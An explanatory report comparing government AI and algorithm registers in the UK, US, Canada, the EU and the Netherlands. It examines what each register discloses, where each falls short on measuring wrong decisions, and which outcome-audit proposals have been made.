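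The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments to publish a record for any tool that deals directly with the public or has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect". A tool has significant influence if it meaningfully assists a decision, even when a person makes the decision. The policy gives triage and scoring as examples. The US Social Security model that moves strong disability claims up the queue would therefore almost certainly need a record under the UK policy, whether or not the agency labels it high-impact.

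| | US inventory | UK standard |
|---|---|---|
| What the government must list | Nearly every use of AI | Tools that influence decisions affecting the public, or deal with the public directly |
| Software without AI | Excluded | Included if it uses statistical models or complex algorithms |
| Earliest stage | Planning or purchase | Pilot |
| Defence ministry | Does not list individual uses | Covered |
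| Basis | Statute | Government policy |

The first phase of the rollout covered 16 ministerial departments and the tax authority. The second covers the remaining departments, along with agencies that provide public services or routinely deal with the public. Councils and police forces can publish records but don't have to, although they make many of the decisions that affect people most directly.

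Whether a tool needs a record depends on how a department uses it. Software that turns handwriting into text is in scope if officials use it to read paper application forms, because poor performance on some handwriting could prevent people from getting a service, but it is out of scope if an archive uses it. Facial recognition is in scope when it compares a passport applicant with a stored photograph, but not when it unlocks an official's phone.

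Other examples in the policy are less convincing. It excludes software that decides whether two records describe the same person, because an organisation might use it to clean up a database. If that database later determines who gets a pension, a wrong match could merge two people's work histories, and the official handling the claim might never know that software was involved. The policy also excludes individual officials' ad hoc use of assistants such as Copilot to summarise meetings, but includes tools that summarise public submissions for officials to act on. It is unclear which rule applies when a caseworker pastes a claimant's letter into Copilot.

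### Exemptions and enforcement

Officials should decide what to withhold by imagining a Freedom of Information Act request for the full record. They should publish whatever they would release, and remove or generalise whatever they would redact. They should publish nothing only if they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, which the policy expects to be rare. The policy specifically warns about commercial secrecy. Suppliers who want to sell software for decisions about the public should be comfortable with this much openness, and departments should tell them so when they invite bids.

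The policy gives two examples of how to mark a field as exempt, and a department may follow either. The first is just the words "EXEMPT: National security", which a reader has to take on trust. The second explains that details of the data could help malicious people evade the tool and cites the relevant section of the Act, so a reader can assess the reason.

Someone whose freedom-of-information request is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner, but nobody can appeal against the answer to the imaginary request. Readers who doubt an exemption can instead request the unpublished text themselves. Such requests produced the fairness analysis of the Universal Credit model and the results of the Housing Benefit tool, both from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP).

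The standard is government policy, so a department that ignores it breaks no law. The government enforces it through funding, according to a February 2026 answer by Ian Murray, a minister at the science and technology department, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). A team that requests money for an in-scope tool receives it only after committing to publish a record. This gives the government some leverage over new projects, but the record is not due until the tool reaches the pilot stage, when the team already has its money. The requirement also seems unlikely to cover older tools that departments pay for out of their running costs, or tools that staff build without asking for a budget.

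### What 125 records can and cannot count

The British government does not know how many AI tools it runs. Murray told Parliament that no single mandatory reporting system "centrally tallies every operational tool". Eleven days earlier, according to Parallel Parliament, he had answered a question about a register of AI systems by pointing to the ATRS repository. The answers are consistent because the repository covers only in-scope tools that someone has written a record for.

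In November 2026 a minister said that the government does not track AI models centrally either. That month the MP Ben Spencer asked whether the Department for Work and Pensions used any Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and the department replied that it did not (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). The answer covers only that department, so without central tracking, anyone who wants to know about the whole government has to ask each department in turn.

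The closest American figure to the 125 British records is the roughly 227 high-impact uses in deployment, not the full 3,611 entries. Even that match is loose, because the British total includes pilots, public chatbots and voluntary records. Of the 36 records that the Government Digital Service described as recent in May 2025, ten came from local government and the devolved administrations of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. One of the records covers the supercomputer that the Met Office uses to forecast the weather.

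The total also doesn't show whether departments are complying, because readers don't know how many in-scope tools each department has. Departments should have these numbers, since the Government Digital Service asked every organisation to map its tools before writing records. If a department reported 40 in-scope tools and had published 25 records, readers would know that the other 15 were late or exempt. Publishing the number need not reveal anything about secret tools, just as the American count of waivers for secret uses does not.

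### What the template asks about performance

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), which explains how to fill in the template, describes several fields that the US form lacks. Teams explain how they did the job before they had the tool, what alternatives they considered, how many decisions the tool affects, what the official sees and how a person reviews the output. Another field covers model performance.

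The guidance lets each team choose "which metrics are most appropriate and useful". It suggests, among others, accuracy, precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the tool catches), and asks teams to describe any tests of how the model performs for different groups. Some freedom is sensible because a chatbot and a fraud model fail in different ways, but it also lets a department pick the most flattering number. The invented fraud tool in the section on wrong decisions was 95% accurate, but only 15% of its flags were right. A department could record only the accuracy figure and still have answered the question.

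To show what good answers look like, the guidance follows a fictional council that uses software to allocate places at secondary schools:

| Subject | What the fictional council writes | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Saves four weeks' work for five employees and reduces errors | The error rate before and after |
| Previous process | Spreadsheets that rely heavily on one person | How often that person made mistakes |
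| Scale | About 3,000 decisions a year | Nothing more |
| Human review | Staff check the allocations and can override them | How many they change |
| Model performance | The software runs without errors and meets its objectives, with a fairness score above 0.85 for sex and religion | How many children it put in the wrong school |
| Appeals | Parents have two weeks to appeal to a human officer | How many appeal, and how many win |

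The council also writes that it collects figures on overrides and successful appeals, but the example doesn't include them. A team that copied the example would tell the public that it has these figures but not what they are.

The fairness score measures whether children in different groups get their preferred school at similar rates. If the score is a ratio of those rates, a council where 80% of boys and 68% of girls got their preferred school would score 0.85. The score doesn't measure whether the software applied the admissions rules correctly, so software that made the same mistakes for both sexes could still score 1.

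The template lets a department publish its tool's error rate in the performance field, the old process's error rate in the field before it, and the override rate under human review. An American agency would have to fit all of that into a box about expected benefits. But the guidance requires none of these figures, and the people who check the records don't ask whether the tool works. They check that the language is accessible and that the team has completed every applicable field, and the guidance describes this check as "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself".

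Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. Teams are unlikely to run a new evaluation in that time to fill in one field, so the record can be only as good as the testing they have already done.

The guidance recommends that teams review their records every few months. GOV.UK archives dated earlier versions, so outsiders can see what a department has changed, which is harder with American files that agencies revise in place. Teams don't have to rewrite old records when the template changes, so records from different years may contain answers to different questions. The Government Digital Service introduced the fourth version of the template in May 2025, with clearer prompts and a better fit for ready-made tools such as language models.

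### Numbers in the published records

The record for DWP's Universal Credit advances model, which flags risky requests for loans against a first benefit payment, does include figures. DWP reports making 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, and the average works out at about £570. The department estimates that it loses between zero and £60 million a year to fraud and error on advances, and the top figure equals about 105,000 average advances. The model led staff to reject roughly 2,300 requests a year, going by the total that the department gave MPs. Up to about 45 bad advances could have gone out for every request that staff rejected because of the model.

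The record's only performance figure is expressed as a multiple of the figure for a control group, which doesn't narrow this down. The department also says the model "contributed to more than halving the estimated scale of the problem", which would be true whether the model caused nearly all of the reduction or very little of it.

His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) has a record for software that scores each note prison officers write about "key work", their regular one-to-one sessions with prisoners, from 0 to 4. According to HMPPS, the team compared a generative AI approach with a conventional machine-learning model, and preferred the conventional model because it agreed more often with existing scores and cost less to run. This is a fair way to choose between two models, but a reader who knows only that one agreed more often can't tell whether it agreed 95% of the time or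 65%, and the existing scores may be wrong.

HMPPS adds that it makes no operational decisions directly from the scores, but they feed into red, amber or green ratings for each prison, which prisons can see on an internal website. A prison can improve a red rating by teaching officers to write better notes, even if the sessions don't improve.

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) also uses a traffic-light system. It rates garages that carry out the MOT, Britain's annual roadworthiness test, and the people who do the testing. Examiners use the ratings, along with other information, to decide which garages to visit. The agency could easily measure how useful the ratings are, but it would have to visit some garages at random. Suppose examiners find serious problems at 60 of 200 garages rated red, or 30%. If they find such problems at only 10% of randomly chosen garages, the rating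 is useful. If they find them at 30% of those as well, the rating is no better than choosing at random.

Some of the more consequential tools have records only because a public body volunteered to publish them. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published a record for DARAT, a tool for assessing risk in domestic abuse cases, while it was still in development and before any officer had used it for operational decisions. The forces write that the existing checklist, DASH, was never designed to predict risk and that its risk levels "lack precision". DASH gives them a baseline for judging DARAT. If they later run both on the same past cases and publish the results, they will give the public better evidence than most mandatory records do.

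Test results can also appear outside the repository. In April 2025 the Home Office published a research report on trials of two AI tools for asylum decisions, one that summarises a case for the official and one that searches policy documents. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) argues that the public evidence on the two tools calls their accuracy into question. The group campaigns against many government uses of AI, so its conclusion needs checking against the Home Office's report. Anyone judging a British tool should look for an evaluation as well as a record, because the record may not link to it.

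A UK government press release announcing one batch of records says they show how trained staff remain responsible for the final decision when civil servants use the tools to speed up decisions. The batch includes the Home Office's Complexity Application Routing Solution. Under the scope policy, software that scores a case's complexity and assigns a caseworker accordingly needs a record only if the department finds that the routing could affect decisions. This is the right test because an official who makes every final decision may still treat a file differently because of how it was routed. Canada has faced the same problem with routing visa applications.

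### Canada's score before launch

The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for Canada's federal administration, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Before using such a system, a department must fill in an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The score comes about in three steps:

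1. Answers about risk, such as whose rights the decision affects, whether the harm is reversible and what data the system uses, add up to a raw impact score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum.
2. Answers about safeguards, such as consultation and checks on data quality, add up to a separate mitigation score. If it reaches 80% of its maximum, the questionnaire takes 15% off the raw impact score.
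3. The result puts the system in one of four levels: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

Suppose a benefits office's system has a raw impact score of 58% and a mitigation score of 82%. A 15% deduction lowers the raw score by 8.7 points to 49.3%, which is Level II. With a mitigation score of 78%, there would be no deduction, and the system would be Level III.

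The difference matters because the directive attaches duties to each level:

| Level | Expected impact | Expert review | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Not required | Software may decide alone |
| II | Moderate | At least one form | Software may decide alone |
| III | High | At least one form | A person must decide |
| IV | Very high | At least two forms | A person must decide |

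In the example, four points on the mitigation score determine whether a person has to make the final decision. Those points come from the department's own answers, which mostly measure process. An office can earn them by documenting how it handles complaints or poor data, so two offices with very different error rates could get the same score. The deduction is sensible in principle because good safeguards reduce the harm a system can do, but the questionnaire doesn't measure whether the safeguards work.

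The Canadian method still has a clear advantage over the American label. An American agency can take a tool out of the high-impact class with one stock sentence, while a Canadian department has to answer dozens of specific questions. Because the department publishes its answers, an outsider who disagrees with the level can point to the answer that produced it.

Some duties apply at every level. Departments must test for unintended bias before launch, monitor outcomes on a schedule and tell people how they can challenge a decision. They must also publish information on how effective and efficient the system is at meeting the programme's objectives. The US inventory and the British standard have no equivalent of this last duty, which on paper comes closest to requiring an outcome measure. But the directive doesn't specify a measure, so a department whose programme aims to decide cases faster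 could report shorter waits and nothing about wrong refusals.

### Visa triage and the AI Register

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. The department began in 2018 with online applications from China and India, and later added other countries. The software identifies routine applications and automatically marks those applicants as meeting the eligibility requirements. An officer then checks whether anything bars them from entering Canada, such as a criminal record, and makes the final decision. Officers assess the remaining applications in full. The software cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. The department assessed it at Level II.

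That design removes the most obvious danger, but wrong refusals can still affect applicants from some countries more than others. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply from each of two countries. The software marks 600 applications from the first country as routine but only 300 from the second, perhaps because past officers approved fewer people from there. Officers read the rest in full and wrongly refuse 5% of those from each country. That makes 20 wrong refusals for the first country and 35 for the second, although the software refused nobody.

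The published assessment shows the steps in this process, the level and the answers behind it. The difference between 20 and 35 would appear only in data on outcomes. To estimate it, the department could have officers fully assess a random sample of the routine applications, without telling them how the software had sorted the files, and compare the results by country. This would also show how often the software passes people who do not qualify.

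The assessments cover only systems involved in decisions about people. For a wider view, Canada launched an AI Register in November 2025, listing 409 systems from 42 institutions. Shafqat Ali, the president of the Treasury Board, calls it "an important step in building public trust" in the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). According to the announcement, the government has used AI for decades, so the register's first total reflects what departments have accumulated and gives little indication of how fast they are adopting AI.

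About 86% of the systems, or roughly 350, are internal, meaning that government employees use them. Internal systems can still affect the public, so it helps to check what each one does. For example, visa officers are government employees, and the software that sorts their files affects every applicant.

The register has a field for results, which the US form lacks. A department could use it to report a measured error rate, but could just as easily enter the hours it hopes to save. Das, Tessono and colleagues found that the register has the same gap on operator training as the US inventory.

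The two Canadian instruments are most useful together. If the register describes a system that helps officials decide about individuals, the reader can search the government's open-data portal for the system's impact assessment. A missing assessment doesn't prove that the department broke the rules. The directive doesn't apply to systems that departments bought or built before April 2020, and the department may have judged that the system plays no part in a decision. The reader can ask the department why the assessment is missing. The government is due to publish a second edition of the register by the end of 2026, which will allow the first comparison of the same systems over time.

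## How the European Union and its members report

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that binds all 27 member states, will require public bodies to register their high-risk AI in a single database. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and the database is probably not running yet. Until then, anyone who wants to know which AI European governments use has to rely on national registers. The Dutch register is the largest.

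### Who registers what

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. An agency that buys software is a deployer, and one that builds its own tool is both. Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses in government, in areas such as policing, border control, hiring, education and public benefits. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring and CV-sorting software as examples.

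The European Commission's *Annex VIII* sets out three forms:

| Who registers | What they register | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | The system | Purpose, data and operating logic, status, countries, instructions for use |
| Provider that has judged its Annex III system not to be high-risk | The system | Purpose, status, the exemption it relies on |
| Public body that uses a high-risk system | Its own use | A link to the provider's entry, summaries of two impact assessments |

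Private companies that use the same software don't have to register their use. Safety systems for services such as water and electricity go into national databases, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The European database will list systems separately from their uses, which avoids the US inventory's problem of counting one product several times. If one company sells a scoring tool to 40 city councils, the database will have one entry for the tool and 40 for its uses, so a reader can count either.

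None of the three forms has a field for errors, overrides or appeals. The instructions for use come closest, because the Act requires providers to state the system's accuracy there. That figure comes from the provider's own testing, so a council whose claimants differ from the people in the test could get quite different results, and it has nowhere in the database to report them.

The Act also lets a provider conclude that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This resembles the American "presumed high-impact but not high-impact" label, except that the provider (the seller, for purchased software) makes the judgement and can never exempt a system that profiles individuals. The Social Security model that moves strong disability claims up the queue would probably count as profiling.

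A provider that claims the exemption still has to register. In July 2026, lawmakers adopted an amendment to the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which kept this requirement but shortened the form. Providers now name the exemption but no longer summarise their reasons for claiming it. They must still write an assessment, which national authorities can request. US agencies have to publish a reason, even if it is a stock sentence, so on this point the US inventory now gives the public more information.

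### The closed part of the database

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that the public can't see. According to the European Commission's *Article 49*, only the Commission and certain national authorities, mostly data protection regulators, have access to it.

The closed section also contains less information. *Annex II* by Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, reproduces the forms and marks the items that don't apply to these systems. Providers leave out the data the system uses, its operating logic and the instructions for use, and public bodies leave out the summaries of both impact assessments. If a provider has judged a police tool not to be high-risk, the entry doesn't include the exemption the provider relied on. The regulators can request documents, but they would have to suspect a problem first.

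Some secrecy is reasonable, since a smuggler could use a description of a border system's logic to evade the system. But the rule covers a whole area of government, regardless of how sensitive each tool is. The public US inventory lists both the Hurricane Score and the Mobile Fortify app, but European versions of these tools would almost certainly go into the closed section.

### What public bodies and providers report after registration

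Three other duties in the Act produce information about high-risk systems. Much of it goes to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

| Duty | Who sees the information | Whether it measures results |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | The regulator, and the public in summary | No, because the public body writes it before first use |
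| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | The provider, and the regulator on request | Partly, through data on the software's performance |
| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | The regulator | Only individual cases of harm |

In a fundamental rights impact assessment, a public body describes how and how often it will use the system, whom it could affect and what harm it could do. It also states who will oversee the system and how people can complain. An auditor could later check whether the body kept these commitments. The 2026 amendment lets public bodies refer to their data protection assessment instead of repeating it, and the Commission's AI Office must produce a template questionnaire. A standard questionnaire would make assessments easier to compare, but it could also lead to identical answers, as it did among American agencies.

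Monitoring after release could produce real performance figures. Providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their working lives, including data from deployers, although police forces don't have to hand over sensitive operational data. The Act defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose" (quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The figures would therefore measure the software, not the decisions officials make with it, and would be the same whether officials checked every flag or none.

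The Commission was originally going to impose a single template for the monitoring plan. The amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can adapt monitoring to their own organisations. Two companies selling fraud-detection models may therefore measure performance differently, and a public body choosing between them couldn't compare the results.

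Providers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, and less time after a death. The definition covers serious harm to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Refusals of benefits by a model because of claimants' ethnic origin should qualify. An office that wrongly refuses 5% of claims through ordinary mistakes probably wouldn't have to report any of them. Readers can't calculate an error rate from the reports, because three incidents could come from a thousand decisions or a million.

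Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can request documentation on these systems. Under the amendment, they must ask the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the provider or public body if necessary. They can still ask the provider or public body directly where other laws already give them that power. Members of the public have no similar right under the Act and would have to use their national freedom-of-information law.

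### The dates, and the missing database

The amendment changed the timetable for high-risk AI but not the Act's general start date (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including the articles on registration, monitoring and incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules for Annex III systems, including the test for what is high-risk and the duty to assess fundamental rights |
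| 2 August 2028 | The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management. Providers still lack the standards that would help them show they have tested a system properly.

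On paper, the duty to register high-risk systems has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone Article 49. But it did postpone the article that defines high-risk systems, so until December 2027 there is arguably nothing to register. *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026), published by the news site Euractiv, reported that companies might still have to register by August, and that the Commission did not expect to open the database until the second half of 2027.

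A European Commission website already describes itself as "the official database for high-risk AI systems", but its welcome page, *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, carries the heading "POC", which presumably stands for proof of concept. The page is weak evidence that anyone can register a system, and weaker evidence that the database has any entries.

When the database opens, it will be missing many of the systems governments already use. A benefits office that launches a fraud model in November 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, as long as it doesn't significantly change the model's design. The amendment also extends this grace period to later copies of the same model, so an office that would rather not publish its impact assessment has a reason to launch early. For several years, a member state may have few entries only because its systems are old.

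### The Dutch register

The Dutch government opened its Algorithm Register in December 2022. It covers ministries, agencies and municipalities. Along with AI, it includes systems that follow fixed rules, which the US inventory leaves out.

In the Dutch register, organisations describe a system's purpose, impact, data, supplier and legal basis. They also explain the considerations behind using it, how a person intervenes and how they manage the risks. Das and Guha, who compared registers around the world in mid-2026, found that the form has no field for appeals or external evaluation. They counted 1,507 Dutch records, 91% of them for systems in operation. Their figures imply that organisations filled in about 84% of the available fields on average.

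A well-completed entry doesn't show how many entries are missing. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits central government, asked 70 organisations what AI they were using or trying out, and they reported 433 systems. Only about 5% of these were in the public register, or roughly 22. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433. The register has grown a good deal since then, so the 5% is probably out of date. But the court's method would still work for any government. (The court has separately examined how individual algorithms work.)

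Researchers have also criticised the idea behind the early European registers. Das and colleagues cite a warning that registers can take systems out of their political context, even where similar systems have already caused documented harm in the welfare state. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, the authorities demanded money back from thousands of innocent families. A register entry could accurately describe the risk model's purpose, data and legal basis without mentioning this. A field for known harms or court rulings would help, and organisations could fill it in without revealing how the model works.

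### Germany and the Commission's own list

Das and Guha found national registers in 17 countries, but not in Germany, although the German federal government publishes a catalogue of its AI systems. The catalogue is called the *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), so a search for registers could easily miss it. Because Das and Guha excluded lists covering a single city or agency, any German systems in their data must come from international lists.

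The main international list for Europe is Public Sector Tech Watch, a European Commission observatory that collects examples of new technology in government. It covers some countries outside the EU, including the UK and Norway. Its AI records come from 1,415 organisations, none of which supplies more than 1.1% of the records. In the US inventory, the five largest contributors supply 58.2% of the records.

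About 41% of the observatory's records describe pilots and 43% describe systems in use, so it is useful for seeing what European officials are trying out. It is a poor measure of how much AI they use, because its examples don't come from a defined population of systems. It also can't replace the AI Act's database, because offices have no duty to submit their systems and can leave out embarrassing ones.

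### Ranking countries by their registers

Many governments use AI without keeping a register. An OECD survey cited by Das and Guha found that 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government. Only three of them had a mandatory repository of uses, and another ten had a voluntary one.

Das and Guha compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries, from 17 national and international sources. (They analysed two of the international lists as one, so some of their calculations use 16.) They sorted the sources' many columns into 23 shared subjects, such as supplier, legal basis and human involvement, and recorded which subjects each source covered and how often organisations filled them in. Every source had a field for the system's name and the organisation responsible. Fields that would help someone challenge a decision were rare:

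- appeals: the United States only
- risks: the United States and the Netherlands
- legal basis: France and the Netherlands
- external evaluation: the United States and France

The British result needs correcting because the full British template covers appeals and risks, as the fictional school council's record shows. Das and Guha probably worked from the summary data for each record, which has fewer fields. Canada's impact assessments are also separate from its AI Register. The list above therefore fairly describes the files that researchers can download and compare, but it leaves out information that governments publish elsewhere.

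The United States covers 21 of the 23 subjects, the most of any country, but has the lowest average completion, at 54.9%. Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore all reach 100%. A ranking by completion would therefore put the United States last, but multiplying completion by the number of subjects gives a different order:

| Register | Subjects covered | Average completion | Subjects filled in per entry, roughly |
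|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21 | 54.9% | 11.5 |
| Singapore | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| Argentina | 5 | 100% | 5 |

On this measure, an average American entry contains more than twice as much as an Argentine one. A government can raise its completion rate by asking its agencies fewer questions. If OMB deleted every risk question, the US rate would probably rise.

Some blanks in the American data are also legitimate. Agencies had to answer the question on appeals only for high-impact uses in deployment, about 227 of the 3,611 entries. If the average counts every row, that field would be only 6% complete even if every agency complied fully. But agencies also left many required answers blank.

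A high completion rate shows only that the fields contain something. The British records are more than 99% complete, but a field where a department writes "EXEMPT: National security" presumably counts as complete, as would a sentence that an American agency pastes into 32 entries. Checking the quality of the answers means reading a sample of them, which takes much longer than counting blanks.

Ranking countries by the number of systems is also unreliable. If 91% of the Dutch records are for operational systems, the register lists about 1,370 of them. The US inventory lists between 1,100 and 1,450 uses fully in operation, though the US has roughly 19 times as many people. This doesn't necessarily mean the Netherlands uses more AI, because its register includes municipalities and rule-based systems, while the US inventory covers only federal AI. Almost 45% of the US entries and 65.5% of Colombia's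 are still in development, so a total can also reflect a government's plans more than its current use.

There is little sign that governments are copying one another's forms, which might make registers easier to compare. Das and Guha scored each pair of sources by dividing the number of subjects both covered by the number that at least one covered, and the average was 0.53. Registers that started within two years of each other were hardly more alike (0.54) than those that started further apart (0.50), and the difference could easily be chance. The registers also have different purposes. Das and colleagues cite research comparing China with Britain, which found that registers can be used for anything from public disclosure to approving products before they go on the market.

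### Two lists of the same country

Das and Guha also checked whether national registers and international lists include the same systems. They generated 490 possible matches from names, organisations, links and descriptions, reviewed them by hand and confirmed 81. The international list in this table is Public Sector Tech Watch, except for the United States, where it is a small collection by the Policy Innovation Lab and the US Agency for International Development.

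| Country | Systems in the national register | Systems in the international list | Confirmed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 |
| United States | 3,611 | 10 | 1 |

Almost three quarters of the systems the observatory lists for Norway are also in the national register, compared with 6 of 135 for the UK. The true number of matches may be higher, because a system may have a different name in each list and translation into English makes matching harder.

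Biologists use overlap like this to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some fish, release them, catch a second batch and count how many are marked. The estimate is the first catch times the second, divided by the number caught twice. For Norway this gives about 240 systems (179 × 65 ÷ 48), and for the UK about 3,000 (133 × 135 ÷ 6).

The British figure isn't reliable, because it would fall by half if Das and Guha had missed six matches. The method also assumes that both lists draw at random from the same set of systems, and they don't. The British repository covers tools that affect the public, mainly in central government, while the observatory collects examples from any public body and includes many pilots. In the observatory's Norwegian data, pilots make up 69% of the systems that also appear in the national register and 35% of the others, so the overlap between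 those two lists isn't random either.

Many of the 129 systems may belong to councils, which don't have to publish a record, or may be pilots that have since ended, so the low overlap doesn't prove that the British government is hiding them. Someone looking for AI in a particular British council should search both lists and then ask the council.

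## Auditing outcomes: the proposals and the procedure

A register entry for a system doesn't show how often the office using it makes wrong decisions. Finding that out requires an outcome audit, an independent check of a sample of real decisions to see how many were right and who bore the errors. Few people have done one. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a working public employment agency, notes that little evidence exists on how deployed government systems behave inside the organisations that use them.

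### What each proposal would open to inspection

Das and colleagues had to link three years of the US inventory largely by titles and descriptions. To spare others that work, they propose that OMB give each use a permanent identifier, log every change to the questions, and keep old answers and retired entries visible. An agency that moved a use into or out of the high-impact class would name the responsible office and the evidence it considered, and state whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed. These records would show whether ICE removed country of origin from the Hurricane Score itself or only from its description, but not how often the score was wrong.

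Brookings also wants consistent identifiers, complete answers on risk, and a yearly public assessment of how AI use has changed and how AI helps agencies serve people. An agency could report error rates in that assessment or only success stories.

Official auditors can look inside an agency. GAO's AI accountability framework, published in 2021, groups auditors' questions into governance, data, performance and monitoring. Agencies are supposed to define performance metrics and document the results, but they choose the metrics, so an auditor may find thorough records of the wrong measures. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom have joint guidance on machine learning that covers similar topics, from project management to the model's use in production.

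Campaigners have concentrated on access to audits and hiring tools. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author works at the American Civil Liberties Union, proposes that employers register an audit with the regulator before they use a hiring tool. The regulator would keep every audit in one public archive, and auditors would get deeper access to the tools.

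*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) comes closer to auditing outcomes. It proposes that organisations disclose errors for each group, gaps in the data, uncertainty, how people actually intervened, and what happened after an incident. The paper presents this as a framework that still needs testing. An agency would also have to find its errors before it could publish them.

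*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method for catching errors while an AI system is running. A reviewer checks some of the system's decisions and corrects any mistakes, so errors remain only in unchecked decisions. The method uses a signal such as the AI's stated confidence to choose which decisions to review. It aims to keep the share of uncaught errors below a set limit with as few reviews as possible.

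Suppose an AI system gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong and the office will accept 200 errors, so reviewers have to catch 300. If they pick cases at random, they must check 6,000, because checking 60% of the cases catches about 60% of the errors. If 300 of the errors are among the 2,500 decisions with the lowest confidence scores, they need to check only those. The method assumes that reviewers are always right, which is more plausible for a misread date of birth than for a disputed disability claim.

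| Proposal | What the public body or employer would publish or open | Would anyone learn how often decisions are wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Permanent identifiers, a log of changes, a reason for every new label | No |
| Brookings | Complete risk answers, a yearly assessment | Only if the agency chose to include it |
| GAO's framework | Internal records on governance, data, performance and monitoring | Auditors would, if the agency had measured it |
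| Gerchick and colleagues | Every audit in one archive, more access for auditors | Mostly no, since the audits compare how groups fare |
| *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* | Errors by group, data gaps, uncertainty, human interventions | Yes |
| *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* | Selected decisions, to a reviewer | The office would, approximately |

### Nine Dutch algorithms

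The Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms in 2022. The government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the court used a set it had drawn up the year before. These covered governance, models and data, privacy, and IT controls, with ethics considered in all four. The court published an English summary, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), is in Dutch and appears under the court's Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer.

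| Body | What its algorithm does | Passed? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Yes | |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle owners | Yes | |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Tells councils which welfare payments to check | Yes | |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores applications for pandemic business support | No | IT controls |
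| Benefits department | Assesses housing benefit claims | No | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension claims | No | IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | No | No check for bias, no privacy assessment |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | No | Outsourced without clear agreements |
| Identity data office | Checks the quality of passport photographs | No | Outsourced, and the office can't check it |

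The auditors picked algorithms that had a large effect on people and seemed most likely to go wrong, so their finding of six failures out of nine can't be generalised to the whole government. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one important point. For three of the six, the main problem was that the government body couldn't show who had access to the data or could alter the algorithm. Poor access control is dangerous because an unauthorised change could affect thousands of claims. But the auditors mostly judged controls, so an office could pass while refusing many valid claims.

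The auditors did encounter the question of outcomes at the Netherlands Enterprise Agency. Its model approved low-risk applications automatically, and applicants received the money within five days. Officials decided the rest. The agency used its experience to improve the model but had not analysed the differences between applications and awards. According to the Algemene Rekenkamer, this left open whether the agency was right to grant or refuse the applications. An outcome audit would have started by rechecking some of the automatic approvals and some of the refusals.

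The minister responsible for digital policy asked departments' own experts whether the six algorithms could stay in use while the bodies fixed them, and the experts said they could. Several of the bodies disputed the findings. The court called the responses of the police and the migration directorate worrying.

Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reported that government organisations still didn't know how well 35% of the AI systems in use performed.

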